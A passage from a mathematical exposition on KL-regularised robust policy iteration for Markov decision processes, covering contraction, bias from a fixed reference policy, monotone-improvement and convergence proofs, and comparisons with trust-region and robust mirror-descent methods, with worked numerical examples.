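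Mai and Jaillet also work out what happens when the planner solves the adversary's problem only approximately, as is usual in practice. If each solution is within ξ of the true minimum, the computed values end up within γξ/(1 − γ) of the correct ones. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.01, that is 0.09. The policy is more sensitive, because the formula for π* divides the values by α. Their bound on the error in any action's probability is

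e^{2(ε + ξ)/α} − 1,

where ε is the error in the values. With α = 0.1 and the errors above, this comes to 6.4, which tells the planner nothing about a probability. Solving the adversary's problem ten times more accurately reduces it to 0.22.

### The same theory with one known model

If P contains a single model, the minimum disappears and T becomes the ordinary KL-regularised operator. In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) prove monotonicity, γ-contraction and a unique optimal policy for any strongly convex penalty on the policy, including KL. Their proof depends on the same two properties of the soft maximum, that it never falls when its inputs rise and that adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to its output.

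Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, use the ordinary version to keep a learned policy close to the actions that a planning algorithm proposes. For a given prior, which corresponds to μ, they prove that evaluation converges, that each improvement step never lowers the regularised action values, and that repeating both steps leads to the best regularised policy. They assume bounded rewards, finitely many actions and a bounded KL divergence between policy and prior. The bound on the divergence matters when evaluating a given policy, because the KL penalty is then part of the reward, but it is not needed for T itself.

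The contraction factor is γ with or without an adversary, so it does not show how much work the adversary adds to each round.

### What a fixed reference policy costs

Contraction guarantees that the iteration converges to Q*, which solves the penalised problem rather than the unpenalised one. If μ stays fixed, π* generally has a lower robust return than the best available policy, though the loss has a simple bound.

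Let π₀ be a deterministic policy that is optimal for the unpenalised robust problem. A rectangular set always has one. Let μ_min be the smallest probability that μ gives to π₀'s action in any state. Since π₀ always plays a single action, its KL divergence from μ in state s is log(1/μ(π₀(s) | s)), which is at most log(1/μ_min). Its discounted total charge is therefore at most α log(1/μ_min)/(1 − γ) under every model in P, and

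J(π*) ≥ Ĵ(π*; μ) ≥ Ĵ(π₀; μ) ≥ J(π₀) − α log(1/μ_min)/(1 − γ).

The first inequality holds because the KL penalty is never negative, and the second because π* maximises the surrogate. With α = 0.1, μ_min = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.1 × 0.693/0.1 = 0.69. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10.

Geist and colleagues prove a similar bound for a single known model, using the full range of the penalty over all policies. For KL, their bound depends on the smallest probability μ gives to any action. The bound above depends only on optimal actions, so a reference policy that nearly rules out bad actions does not make it worse.

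For a single decision, the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out. In the one-step example with a rectangular set, the bound is 0.069 and the actual loss is 0.3 − 0.273 = 0.027. When μ splits its probability equally between two actions, the loss in a single decision is at most 0.28α, while the bound is 0.69α.

A poor reference policy can reduce the return far more. Suppose the planner repeatedly chooses, forever, between rewards of 0.54 and 0, with no uncertainty, and μ plays the better action one time in a thousand. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the regularised policy π* plays the better action only 18% of the time. Its return is 0.98 out of a possible 5.4, so the loss is 4.4, which is within the bound of 6.9. π* would never play the better action if μ gave it zero probability.

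Continuous actions need a different comparison, because μ then usually gives each single action a probability of zero and every deterministic policy has an infinite KL charge. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) analyses nearly the same operator in this setting. The idea is to count all the actions within a distance ρ of the best one. Suppose that the optimal action values change by at most L per unit of distance between actions, and let m(ρ) be the least probability that μ gives to any such neighbourhood. The fixed points with and without the penalty then differ by at most

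γ/(1 − γ) × [ Lρ + α log(1/m(ρ)) ].

For actions between 0 and 1, uniform μ, L = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the best choice is ρ = 0.1, and the bound is about 3.0.

Lowering α reduces the bias, and the solution approaches that of the robust problem as α approaches zero. But a small α makes the policy's probabilities more sensitive to errors in the values, as Mai and Jaillet's bound showed. The alternative is to leave α unchanged and set μ to the latest policy after each update, so that the penalty applies only to the change made in that update.

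## Why moving the reference policy gives monotone improvement

In each round i, Robust Regularized Policy Iteration (RRPI) sets the reference policy μ to the current policy π_i, then chooses π_{i+1} to maximise the surrogate Ĵ(π; π_i), which is the worst-case return minus the KL penalty. Lin and colleagues prove in the first half of their Theorem 2 that J(π_{i+1}) ≥ J(π_i), so the robust return J never falls from one round to the next.

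A fixed reference policy does not guarantee monotone improvement. In the one-step example with a rectangular set, α = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the best policy for the surrogate has J = 0.273. Switching to it from a policy that plays B 95% of the time, which has J = 0.295, would lower J.

### The proof

The proof needs two facts about the surrogate when μ = π_i:

- Ĵ(π_i; π_i) = J(π_i), because a policy has zero divergence from itself and so incurs no charge under any model.
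- Ĵ(π; π_i) ≤ J(π) for every policy π, because the KL charge is never negative.

*Proof.* Since π_{i+1} maximises the surrogate,

J(π_{i+1}) ≥ Ĵ(π_{i+1}; π_i) ≥ Ĵ(π_i; π_i) = J(π_i). ∎

This is an instance of the minorise–maximise principle. The planner builds a function that never exceeds the objective and equals it at the current point, then maximises that function. The objective therefore rises by at least as much as the lower function does.

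The argument works for any α above zero, and α can change between rounds. It also works with any penalty that is never negative and is zero at the current policy, rather than only KL divergence. The advantage of KL is that the maximisation over policies has a closed-form solution.

Any policy whose surrogate value exceeds J(π_i) improves on π_i, so the planner can stop the maximisation early or search only among the policies that a neural network can represent. A policy can also improve on π_i without meeting this condition. For example, with an even reference policy and α = 0.1, always playing B has a surrogate value of 0.231, which is below the starting value of 0.250, but its robust return is 0.3.

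The proof does not require P to be rectangular, because it only compares minima over the same set, but solving the subproblem with the Bellman operator does. For a linked set, the operator optimises against a larger, rectangular set, so J over the original set may fall. The guarantee still holds if the planner can maximise the surrogate directly. If one model governs both actions in the one-step example, a single exact update from the even policy reaches the best hedge and raises J from 0.5 to 0.569.

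Lin and colleagues also require the initial policy to give every action a positive probability. Monotone improvement holds without this condition, but an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the sequence may end at a worse policy than it would if every action had started with positive probability.

We can sharpen the proof to give a lower bound on how much J rises. Let p′ be the worst model for π_{i+1}. Under p′, the unpenalised return of π_{i+1} is J(π_{i+1}), and its penalised return is at least Ĵ(π_{i+1}; π_i). The two returns differ by the penalty, so J rises by at least α times the discounted KL divergence that π_{i+1} accumulates under p′. If J stays the same, π_{i+1} must agree with π_i in every state that π_{i+1} reaches under p′.

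However, monotone improvement does not show that the penalty saves computation. With α = 0, the planner would maximise J itself and finish in one round, but with α > 0 it must solve a max-min problem in every round.

### The example, round by round

With a rectangular uncertainty set, the worst-case values are 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. Each update multiplies the odds of playing B by exp(0.1/α), which is e for α = 0.1. The run below starts from the policy that plays A and B with equal probability.

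| Round | Probability of B | J | Best surrogate value from here | Charge in that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.262 | 0.0111 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.273 | 0.281 | 0.0067 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.288 | 0.292 | 0.0031 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.295 | 0.297 | 0.0012 |

Each optimal surrogate value lies between the current J and the next one, as the proof requires. The first, for example, is 0.262, and J rises from 0.250 to 0.273. Adding the KL penalty back to the optimal surrogate value gives the next J. The J values approach 0.3, the best robust return for this set.

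The policy improves faster when the penalty weight α is smaller. With α = 1, the planner needs 30 rounds to reach the policy it reaches in three rounds with α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, a single round raises the probability of B to 0.99995.

### One update with the current action values

To maximise the surrogate fully, the planner has to find the fixed point of the robust KL-regularised operator in every round. A cheaper update uses only the robust action values of the current policy. Let Q_π(s, a) be the worst-case return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on, with no KL charge, and set

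π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( Q_π(s, a)/α ).

For a rectangular set, this update also never lowers J. Let V_π(s) be the average of Q_π(s, ·) under π, and let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to s when the planner follows π′ under its own worst model p′. Then

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ Σ_s d(s) [ E_π′ Q_π(s, ·) − V_π(s) ].

*Proof.* The adversary's best response to π makes Q_π(s, a) no higher than r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p′(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′). Under p′, the value of π′ in state s is the average under π′ of r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p′(s′ | s, a) V_π′(s′). Subtracting V_π(s) gives

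V_π′(s) − V_π(s) ≥ E_π′ Q_π(s, ·) − V_π(s) + γ E[ V_π′(s′) − V_π(s′) ],

where the last average is over the next state under π′ and p′. Applying the same inequality to the next state, and then to each later one, adds up the bracketed terms along the path of π′. ∎

It remains to show that the bracket is never negative. The definition of π′ implies that Q_π equals α log(π′/π) plus a constant in each state. Averaging this under π′ and under π, and subtracting, gives

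E_π′ Q_π − E_π Q_π = α KL(π′‖π) + α KL(π‖π′).

So the update helps in every state, regardless of which states π′ visits. In the first round of the one-step example, the two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120. Their sum multiplied by α = 0.1 is about 0.023, which equals the rise in J from 0.250 to 0.273.

The proof assumes the adversary can respond to each action separately, so it needs a rectangular set. If one model governs several actions, the action values come from the model that is worst for π, but a different model may be worst for π′.

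In the one-step example, the simpler and full updates are identical because the values of the actions don't depend on the policy. They can differ when there are several steps. Suppose the planner first chooses between a sure payoff of 0.23 and moving on to the one-step problem, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and an even policy at both steps. Under the simpler update, moving on is worth 0.9 × 0.250 = 0.225, so the policy shifts slightly towards the sure payoff. The full update replaces 0.250 with the soft maximum, 0.262, which includes the improvement about to happen at the second step. Moving on is then worth 0.236, so the policy shifts slightly towards it. In both cases, the worst-case return from the start rises from 0.2275 to about 0.238, and the simpler update shifts the policy towards moving on in the next round.

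Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, proved the improvement for a single known model. Their algorithm, MPO, makes the KL-regularised update to get an intermediate policy π′, then fits a neural network to π′. This fitting step weakens the guarantee. If the network reproduces π′ exactly, its return cannot fall. Otherwise, they prove that, for small enough steps, the penalised return of π′ does not fall. That penalised return is an upper bound on the return of the network from which the update started, so the network's own return may still drop.

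In practice, MPO limits the average KL divergence instead of fixing α. The exact solution has the same exponential form, with the limit determining α, so the improvement argument still applies. In experiments on three simulated control tasks, a hand-set entropy bonus used in place of the limit worked well only when tuned for each task.

### Why the trust-region bound needs such a large penalty

Lin and colleagues modelled their surrogate on trust-region methods, which also limit how far each update can move the policy. Those methods need a far larger penalty to guarantee improvement because the trust-region surrogate leaves out part of the effect of changing the policy.

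With one known model, the inequality in the last proof becomes an equality, due to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ_s d_π′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_π(s, a).

Here A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is the advantage of action a, and d_π′ counts the new policy's visits. The planner has data only from the old policy, so trust-region methods use the old visit counts d_π in place of d_π′. We write L_π(π′) for the resulting estimate of the new return.

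This estimate can rise while the true return falls. For example, the updated policy π′ might do slightly better in states that π often visits and much worse in one that π rarely visits. If π′ visits that state often, the estimate greatly understates the loss. A planner that can improve every state separately avoids this problem, but when one neural network chooses the actions in all states, improving its choices in some may worsen them in others.

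In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), Schulman and colleagues bound the error for general random policies:

J(π′) ≥ L_π(π′) − C max_s KL(π‖π′)(s), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute advantage. The right side touches J at π and lies below it elsewhere, so this is another case of minorise–maximise.

The constant comes from how quickly the two policies diverge. In each state, the total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Let τ be the largest such distance over all states.

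1. The average advantage of π′ in any state is at most 2τε in size, because the average advantage of π is zero.
2. The two policies can share their random draws so that they disagree with probability at most τ at each step. After t steps, they are in different states with probability at most 1 − (1 − τ)^t.
3. Using the old states at step t therefore causes an error of at most 4τε[1 − (1 − τ)^t]. Discounting and adding up over all steps gives at most 4εγτ²/(1 − γ)².
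4. The squared distance τ² is at most the largest KL divergence.

Using Pinsker's inequality in the last step would replace the KL divergence with half its value, which would halve the constant. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the inequality also makes the bound valid for KL in either direction.

For ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600. RRPI weights the KL penalty by α at every step, so its total weight is at most α/(1 − γ), or 10 when α = 0.1. RRPI can use this smaller weight because its surrogate evaluates the new policy on the states that policy reaches. This requires solving a full planning problem in each round, whereas the trust-region surrogate needs only data from the current policy.

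The two methods can take steps of very different sizes. Suppose a planner chooses forever between two actions, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.3, where γ = 0.99 and the starting policy picks each equally often. The largest advantage is 0.05, so C is 1,980, and maximising the trust-region bound raises the probability of the better action from 0.5 to only 0.501. The KL update with α = 0.1 raises it to 0.731. The trust-region penalty guards against changes in the state distribution, which cannot occur in this problem because the state never changes.

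Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence in their practical algorithm, to allow larger updates. If the limit δ applies to the average divergence over old states, the guarantee becomes much weaker. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that an update could lower the return by as much as

√(2δ) γε′/(1 − γ)²,

where ε′ is the largest average advantage of π′ in any state, in absolute value. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 1, this is 1,400. Rewards between 0 and 1 could never add up to more than 100, so the bound says nothing there. Practical trust-region methods may still work well, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Researchers still build on the original bound, for instance in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026).

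### A reference policy with extra randomness

The guarantee for J also depends on using the current policy itself as the reference. Some methods make the reference more random, so that the policy doesn't settle on one action too early. Raising the current policy to a power c below 1 and rescaling it does this. In a single state, with μ ∝ π_i^c,

α KL(π‖μ) = cα KL(π‖π_i) − (1 − c)α H(π) + constant,

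where H is the entropy. Apart from the constant, the surrogate now touches J plus an entropy bonus, and it is this sum that never falls. J itself can fall. In the one-step example with α = 0.1 and c = 0.5, an update from the policy of round 3 lowers J from 0.295 to 0.292, while the sum rises from 0.305 to 0.306.

In *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026) use such a reference in linear-quadratic control, where a controller steers a linear system to minimise a quadratic cost. Their controller has to learn the system while running it. Data from a fixed linear rule cannot identify the system, so the controller has to keep adding random variation to its actions. They prove that if the reference is exactly the current policy and α is constant, this variation shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. If c is below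 1, the variation stays above a positive floor.

For a known system, they prove that average cost minus an entropy bonus never rises, using the majorise–minimise counterpart of the argument above. Their update only partly minimises the surrogate, so the proof relies on partial progress being enough. The guarantee is weaker when the controller has to estimate the system. The cost then converges up to a bias, provided the updates are small and the data are sufficiently informative. Their problem has no adversary, so the result concerns learning an unknown system rather than the worst case over a set of systems.

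### Improvement under error

So far the planner has known the action values exactly. If it has only estimates Q̂, each within ε_Q of the true value, improvement is no longer certain. Suppose also that the new policy falls short of the best KL-penalised average of Q̂ by at most δ_s in state s. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Iterative Policy Optimization*, prove for a single known or unknown model that

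J(π′) − J(π) ≥ Σ_s d_π′(s) [ α KL(π′‖π)(s) − δ_s − 2ε_Q ].

*Proof.* The old policy incurs no charge, so near-optimality gives E_π′ Q̂ − α KL(π′‖π) ≥ E_π Q̂ − δ_s. Replacing Q̂ with Q_π in the two averages costs at most 2ε_Q. The bracket is therefore a lower bound on the average advantage of π′ in state s, and Kakade and Langford's identity adds these up over the states that π′ visits. ∎

The same bound holds for a rectangular robust problem if Q_π contains the robust action values and the visits are those π′ makes under its own worst-case model. The only change in the proof is that the inequality from the low-compute update replaces the identity.

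Improvement is thus guaranteed only while the KL gain exceeds the errors from evaluation and optimisation, averaged over the visited states. This condition gets harder to meet as the policy converges, because the gain shrinks and any fixed error eventually exceeds it. In the run above with exact values, the KL gain falls from 0.0111 in the first update to 0.0012 in the fourth. With perfect optimisation, the evaluation error would have to stay below about 0.0055 in the first update and 0.0006 in the fourth.

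The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the one-step example, J rises whenever the estimates rank B above A, which they do if each error is below 0.05. Larger errors can reverse the ranking and lower J, but the penalty limits the drop. Suppose the planner estimates A at 0.26 and B at 0.24, an error of 0.06 in each. Choosing the action with the highest estimate would lower J from 0.25 to 0.2. The KL update lowers it only to about 0.245 with α = 0.1, and to about 0.2495 with α = 1. This is a reason to keep a substantial penalty even though the exact theorem holds for any positive α.

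Repeated updates can also average out errors in the estimates Q̂_i. After k updates, the policy is proportional to the initial policy times exp(ΣQ̂_i/α), so errors that change sign from round to round partly cancel, but an error that always favours the same action accumulates.

Errors in solving the adversary's problem also matter for the full surrogate. An approximate search for the worst model can only overestimate the worst-case value. If it overestimates by at most ξ, an apparent gain in the surrogate of more than ξ still guarantees a real gain in J. A smaller apparent gain may only mean that the search missed the worst model for the new policy.

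Jiang and colleagues apply their theory to language models that negotiate over several turns. They fit action values to logged conversations, then train the model to choose responses with high estimated values. Their experiments use no KL penalty, so the theorem guarantees only that any loss is at most (δ + 2ε_Q)/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest optimisation error. With γ = 0.99, ε_Q = 0.01 and perfect optimisation, this bound is 2. The theorem also assumes a uniform error bound, which is hard to satisfy because the estimates are reliable only for responses similar to those in the data.

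An alternative is to shorten each step after computing it. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration mixes the proposed policy π̃ with the current one:

π′ = ζπ̃ + (1 − ζ)π.

For small ζ, the expected gain grows linearly with ζ, while the possible harm from visiting different states grows with ζ². Some positive ζ therefore guarantees an improvement whenever π̃'s advantage over π, averaged over the states π visits, is positive. Finding the best ζ requires knowing the largest differences between the policies across all states, which is rarely practical. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that there were also no versions of the method that kept its guarantee when the planner approximates the value function.

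Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021), in *Cautious Policy Programming*, combine this mixing with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. They point out that regularisation alone does not guarantee improvement at every update, and that performance can still oscillate during learning. Regularisation limits how much consecutive policies can differ, and they use this known limit to choose ζ without the search over all states. Their experiments on classic control problems and Atari games show a trade-off between performance and stability. Their formula for ζ sets the evaluation error to zero for convenience, and they acknowledge that a sensible bound on that error is hard to choose in large problems.

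## From steady improvement to an optimal robust policy

A sequence of policies can improve in every round without converging to the best one. In the one-step example with a rectangular set, suppose the planner starts from an even policy with α = 0.1 and doubles α after each update. Monotone improvement holds for any positive α, so J rises every time. But the log-odds of playing B grow by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, and never reach 2. The probability of B therefore stays below 0.881 and J stays below 0.288, although always playing B would earn 0.3.

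Monotone improvement guarantees only that J converges, because a bounded sequence that never falls must have a limit. Proving that the limit is the best robust return takes a further argument.

### The published proof

The second half of RRPI's Theorem 2 states that the policies converge to an optimal robust policy if α is constant and the first policy has full support (it gives every action a positive probability in every state). More exactly, if the limiting value of action a exceeds that of a′ in some state s, then the ratio π_i(a | s)/π_i(a′ | s) grows without bound.

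The main idea of the proof is sound, but the steps around it have gaps. Each update multiplies the ratio by exp(difference in action values/α). If the action values converge and their limits differ by δ, every factor eventually exceeds exp(δ/(2α)), so the ratio grows geometrically.

Lin and colleagues use one symbol for two functions. In the theorem it stands for the robust action values of policy π_i itself, with no KL penalty, while in the proof it stands for the fixed point of the KL-regularised operator with π_i as the reference. The two functions can rank actions differently. In the two-step example from the previous section, the sure alternative is worth 0.23, and moving on is worth 0.225 under the first function and 0.236 under the second, so only the second ranks moving on higher.

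They also infer from J's convergence that all the action values converge. But J is a single number, averaged over starting states. If two equally likely starting states had values 1 and 2 and swapped them in every round, J would be constant and neither value would converge.

Finally, they treat a policy as optimal if it concentrates on the actions with the highest limiting values. They do not show that the limiting values are also the values of the limiting policy, which this step requires.

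### A complete argument

Assume finitely many states and actions, a compact rectangular set, a constant α and a first policy with full support. We need separate names for the two kinds of value:

- V_i(s) and Q_i(s, a) are the robust values of policy π_i itself, with no KL charge.
- W_i(s) is the best value of the surrogate from state s when π_i is the reference, and G_i(s, a) is the matching action value.

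The same one-step relation links each pair:

Q_i(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) V_i(s′)

G_i(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) W_i(s′)

Since W_i is the soft maximum of G_i under π_i, the update is

π_{i+1}(a | s) = π_i(a | s) exp( (G_i(s, a) − W_i(s))/α ).

*Proof.* The new policy π_{i+1} is the best for the surrogate from every starting state, so the monotone-improvement argument applies to each state separately:

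V_i(s) ≤ W_i(s) ≤ V_{i+1}(s).

In each state s, V_i(s) never decreases as i grows and is bounded, so it converges to some limit V∞(s). W_i(s) lies between consecutive terms of this sequence, so it converges to the same limit. Q_i and G_i then also converge to a shared limit, Q∞(s, a), by the one-step relations.

No action has Q∞(s, a) > V∞(s). If Q∞(s, a) exceeded V∞(s) by some c > 0, then from some round onwards G_i(s, a) − W_i(s) would be at least c/2, and each update would multiply the probability of action a by at least exp(c/(2α)). Since that probability started above zero, it would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.

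In the other direction, the soft maximum W_i(s) never exceeds the largest G_i(s, a), so V∞(s) is at most the largest Q∞(s, a). The two are therefore equal:

V∞(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′) V∞(s′) ].

This is the robust optimality equation. Its operator is a contraction, so the equation has only one solution, the optimal robust value. ∎

The proof applies the exponential formula in every state. But the theorem, as Lin and colleagues state it, allows any policy that maximises the surrogate from the starting distribution, so it does not specify the policy's actions in states the policy never reaches.

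The update from the previous section that uses Q_i in place of G_i converges by the same argument. The soft maximum of Q_i under π_i replaces W_i, and it also lies between V_i and V_{i+1}. The penalty weight α_i may also change between rounds, provided that the sum of 1/α_i over all rounds is infinite, which it was not in the doubling example.

### What full support does

The proof uses full support only once, in the step where the probability of a better action starts above zero and grows. A first policy that gave positive probability to one optimal action in each state would be enough, but the planner does not know in advance which actions are optimal. Lin and colleagues point out that this matters particularly in robust problems, because an action that looks poor under one model may be the best once the adversary has responded.

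If the first policy lacks full support, the limit satisfies the optimality equation restricted to the actions that policy plays, because each update multiplies the old probabilities and so cannot raise one from zero. The policies then approach the best return available with those actions. If the first policy always plays A in the one-step example, every later policy does too, and J stays at 0.2.

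A tiny positive probability only delays convergence. If the first policy plays B one time in a million and α = 0.1, each update adds 1 to B's log-odds, which start at −13.8, so B becomes the more likely action after 14 updates.

### The rate with one known model

When P contains a single model, we can also bound the number of rounds. Let π* be a deterministic optimal policy with return J*, and let π0_min be the smallest probability that the first policy gives to π*'s action in any state. After k updates,

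J* − J(π_k) ≤ α log(1/π0_min) / ( (1 − γ)k ).

*Proof.* Take logarithms in the update and use the one-step relation for G_i:

α log( π_{i+1}(a | s)/π_i(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) W_i(s′) − W_i(s).

If we follow π* from the start, discount this equation at each step and add the results, the W_i terms cancel except at the starting state. The right side becomes J* minus the best surrogate value in round i. This difference is at least J* − J(π_{i+1}).

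Next add over rounds 0 to k − 1. The path distribution of π* is the same in every round, so the logarithms on the left also cancel, leaving the discounted average of α log(π_k/π_0). This is at most α log(1/π0_min)/(1 − γ), because π_k(a | s) ≤ 1. The k gaps in return therefore add up to no more than that amount. The last gap is the smallest, so it is at most the average. ∎

With α = 0.1, π0_min = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.69/k, so 70 rounds guarantee a gap below 0.01. A smaller α lowers the bound in proportion, but each round still requires solving a complete planning problem.

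### Why the sum fails against an adversary

With an adversary, let p_i be the model in P that is worst for W_i. The single-round calculation still bounds J* − J(π_{i+1}) by the discounted average of α log(π_{i+1}/π_i) along the paths of π* under p_i. But p_i can change from round to round, and then the logarithms do not cancel. A rise in an action's probability may get a large weight because π* often visits that state under p_i, while a later fall gets a small weight because π* rarely visits it under the next model. Using one fixed model in every round would restore the cancellation, but it reverses the inequality, because the adversary's choice makes G_i no higher than the fixed model would.

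Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, show how far the worst model can shift when the policy changes. In their example, the adversary decides at state X whether the planner goes next to Y or to Z, and both lead back to X. Every action in Z costs 1. In Y, one action costs more than 1, say 2, and the other is free. If the policy picks the costly action in Y, the adversary always sends the planner there, and with γ = 0.9 the total cost from X is 9.47. If the policy switches to the free action, the adversary sends the planner to Z and the cost falls to 4.74. The planner never visits Y under the new worst model, so an estimate based on visits under that model would show no improvement from the change.

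A weaker rate survives for every compact rectangular set:

J* − J(π_k) ≤ α log(1/π0_min) / ( (1 − γ) k^{1−γ} ),

where J*, π* and π0_min now refer to the robust problem.

*Proof.* Let V*(s) be the optimal robust value and let m_j be the largest gap V*(s) − W_j(s) over all states. Fix a state s and let a be π*'s action there. Since π_k(a | s) ≤ 1, the differences G_j(s, a) − W_j(s) for rounds 0 to k − 1 add up to at most α log(1/π0_min). By the contraction argument, V*(s) − G_j(s, a) is at most γm_j. Adding the two gives

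Σ_j [ V*(s) − W_j(s) ] ≤ γ Σ_j m_j + α log(1/π0_min).

The gaps on the left never grow from one round to the next, so the last is at most their average. This holds in every state, so

m_{k−1} ≤ [ γ(m_0 + … + m_{k−1}) + α log(1/π0_min) ] / k.

Solving this recursion from k = 1 upwards gives the stated bound on m_{k−1}, and J* − J(π_k) is no larger than m_{k−1}. ∎

This argument compares values state by state without averaging over visits, so changes in the worst model do not affect it. However, it gives a much smaller exponent. With the numbers used above, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.35, compared with 0.0007 for one known model. The bound of 0.35 is probably pessimistic, because it allows a different state to have the largest gap in every round without any penalty to the adversary.

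In the long run, convergence is much faster than either bound suggests. Let c be the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best one in its state, measured by the optimal robust values. Once the values have nearly settled, each round multiplies the probability of every suboptimal action by about exp(−c/α) or less. The remaining gap in any state is at most

max over s of Σ_a π_i(a | s) [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

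where Q* contains the optimal robust action values, so the gap shrinks geometrically too. In the one-step example, c and α are both 0.1, and the gap eventually falls by a factor of e per round. The sum of the remaining gaps is then finite, so the relative probabilities of tied optimal actions also settle, and the policies themselves converge, sometimes to a random policy. None of this shows when the fast phase begins, which can be late if c is small.

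### Robust mirror descent

Li and colleagues study a family of updates called robust policy mirror descent. With a KL penalty, the method uses the update that needs less computation, π_{i+1} ∝ π_i exp(ηQ_i), with step size η = 1/α. They assume a compact rectangular set of models, finitely many states and actions, and exact robust action values. The method avoids RRPI's inner planning problem, but it must still find the worst model for the current policy in each round.

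To handle the changing model, they let the step size grow. Let ρ be the distribution of starting states, and measure how often π* visits each state by discounted frequencies that add up to 1. M is the largest ratio of such a frequency to ρ(s), over all states and all models in P. M′ is the largest ratio between the frequencies of the same state under two different models. If the step size grows in each round by a factor of at least

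M′ / ( 1 − (1 − γ)/M ),

the gap shrinks in each round by a factor of 1 − (1 − γ)/M, apart from an added term that shrinks at the same rate. Growing steps work because they reduce the weight of each later logarithm by enough to cover any shift in the visits.

The constants can be very large. For a uniform ρ, Li and colleagues suggest taking M′ = |S|/(1 − γ). With 25 states and γ = 0.9, M′ is 250 and M can be as high as 25. The planner must then divide α by about 251 in every round, so an initial α of 0.1 falls below 0.000002 after two updates. By then the KL penalty has almost vanished, and the method is nearly the same as robust policy iteration. The guaranteed factor per round is 0.996, so cutting the gap by a factor of 100 could take about 1,150 rounds. Robust policy iteration without the KL term needs at most 44, because each round raises the values at least as much as one application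 of the robust Bellman operator.

The theorem therefore does not show that a KL penalty speeds up exact planning, and is more useful as a basis for learning from samples. Li and colleagues prove that, when the planner can interact only with the nominal model and has to estimate the robust action values, the gap shrinks at the same kind of rate until it reaches the noise level. Finding a policy within ε of the best therefore takes roughly 1/ε² samples.

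They also analyse constant step sizes, which are closer to how RRPI works. With squared Euclidean distance in place of the KL divergence, the number of rounds needed is of order max{1/ε, 1/(ηε²)} for any rectangular set. For other penalties, they require every P(s, a) to have a curved boundary, as an ellipsoid does, so that the worst model changes smoothly with the policy. They also require the divergence of π* from every possible policy to be bounded. This rules out KL, because KL(π*‖π) grows without limit as the probability π gives to π*'s action approaches zero.

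### Robust policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that such a method can reach a global optimum rather than stop at a local one, even though J is generally not concave in the policy. In each round, an inner loop finds a model whose return is within a tolerance ε_t of the worst case, and the outer loop takes a gradient step against that model and projects the result back onto the set of valid policies. Each round's tolerance must be at most γ times the previous one. With γ = 0.9, a tolerance that starts at 0.1 must be below 0.001 after 44 rounds, so the early searches for the worst model can be rough.

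*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) replaces the projected gradient step with mirror descent and extends the global convergence guarantee to softmax policies, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable parameter. This is a step towards neural-network policies, which usually have a softmax output when actions are discrete.

The inner loop can take a lot of computation, and *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) removes it by updating the policy and the model together. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to reach a gap of ε, so halving the gap can take 16 times as many steps, though each step involves much less computation. In the paper's experiments, convergence was faster and more stable than with a double loop. The case for double loops in the other 2024 paper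 also rests partly on their performance in experiments, so the evidence does not clearly favour either design.

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add constraints to the problem, such as a limit on expected damage that must hold under the worst model. Their planner holds a reference policy fixed for several updates and then moves it, much as RRPI does. They note that, in the non-robust method they build on, measuring the penalty from the previous policy instead of a uniform one allows convergence to the unregularised optimum. They assume that the uncertainty set is convex and either rectangular or state-rectangular, that every state has a positive starting probability, and that under each model some policy satisfies the constraints by a positive margin.

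With exact values and a squared-distance penalty, the gap to the optimum after T updates is of order 1/T. For an entropy-regularised objective it is of order e^{−T}, but that objective generally has a different optimal policy. When the algorithm has to estimate values from samples and uses a KL penalty, the gap is of order T^{−1/3}, so a tenfold reduction takes about 1,000 times as much data. For problems without constraints, a 2024 mirror-descent method by Wang and Petrik reportedly converges at a rate of 1/T for softmax policies and at an exponential rate when the algorithm adjusts the action probabilities directly.

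### KL steps as averages of past values

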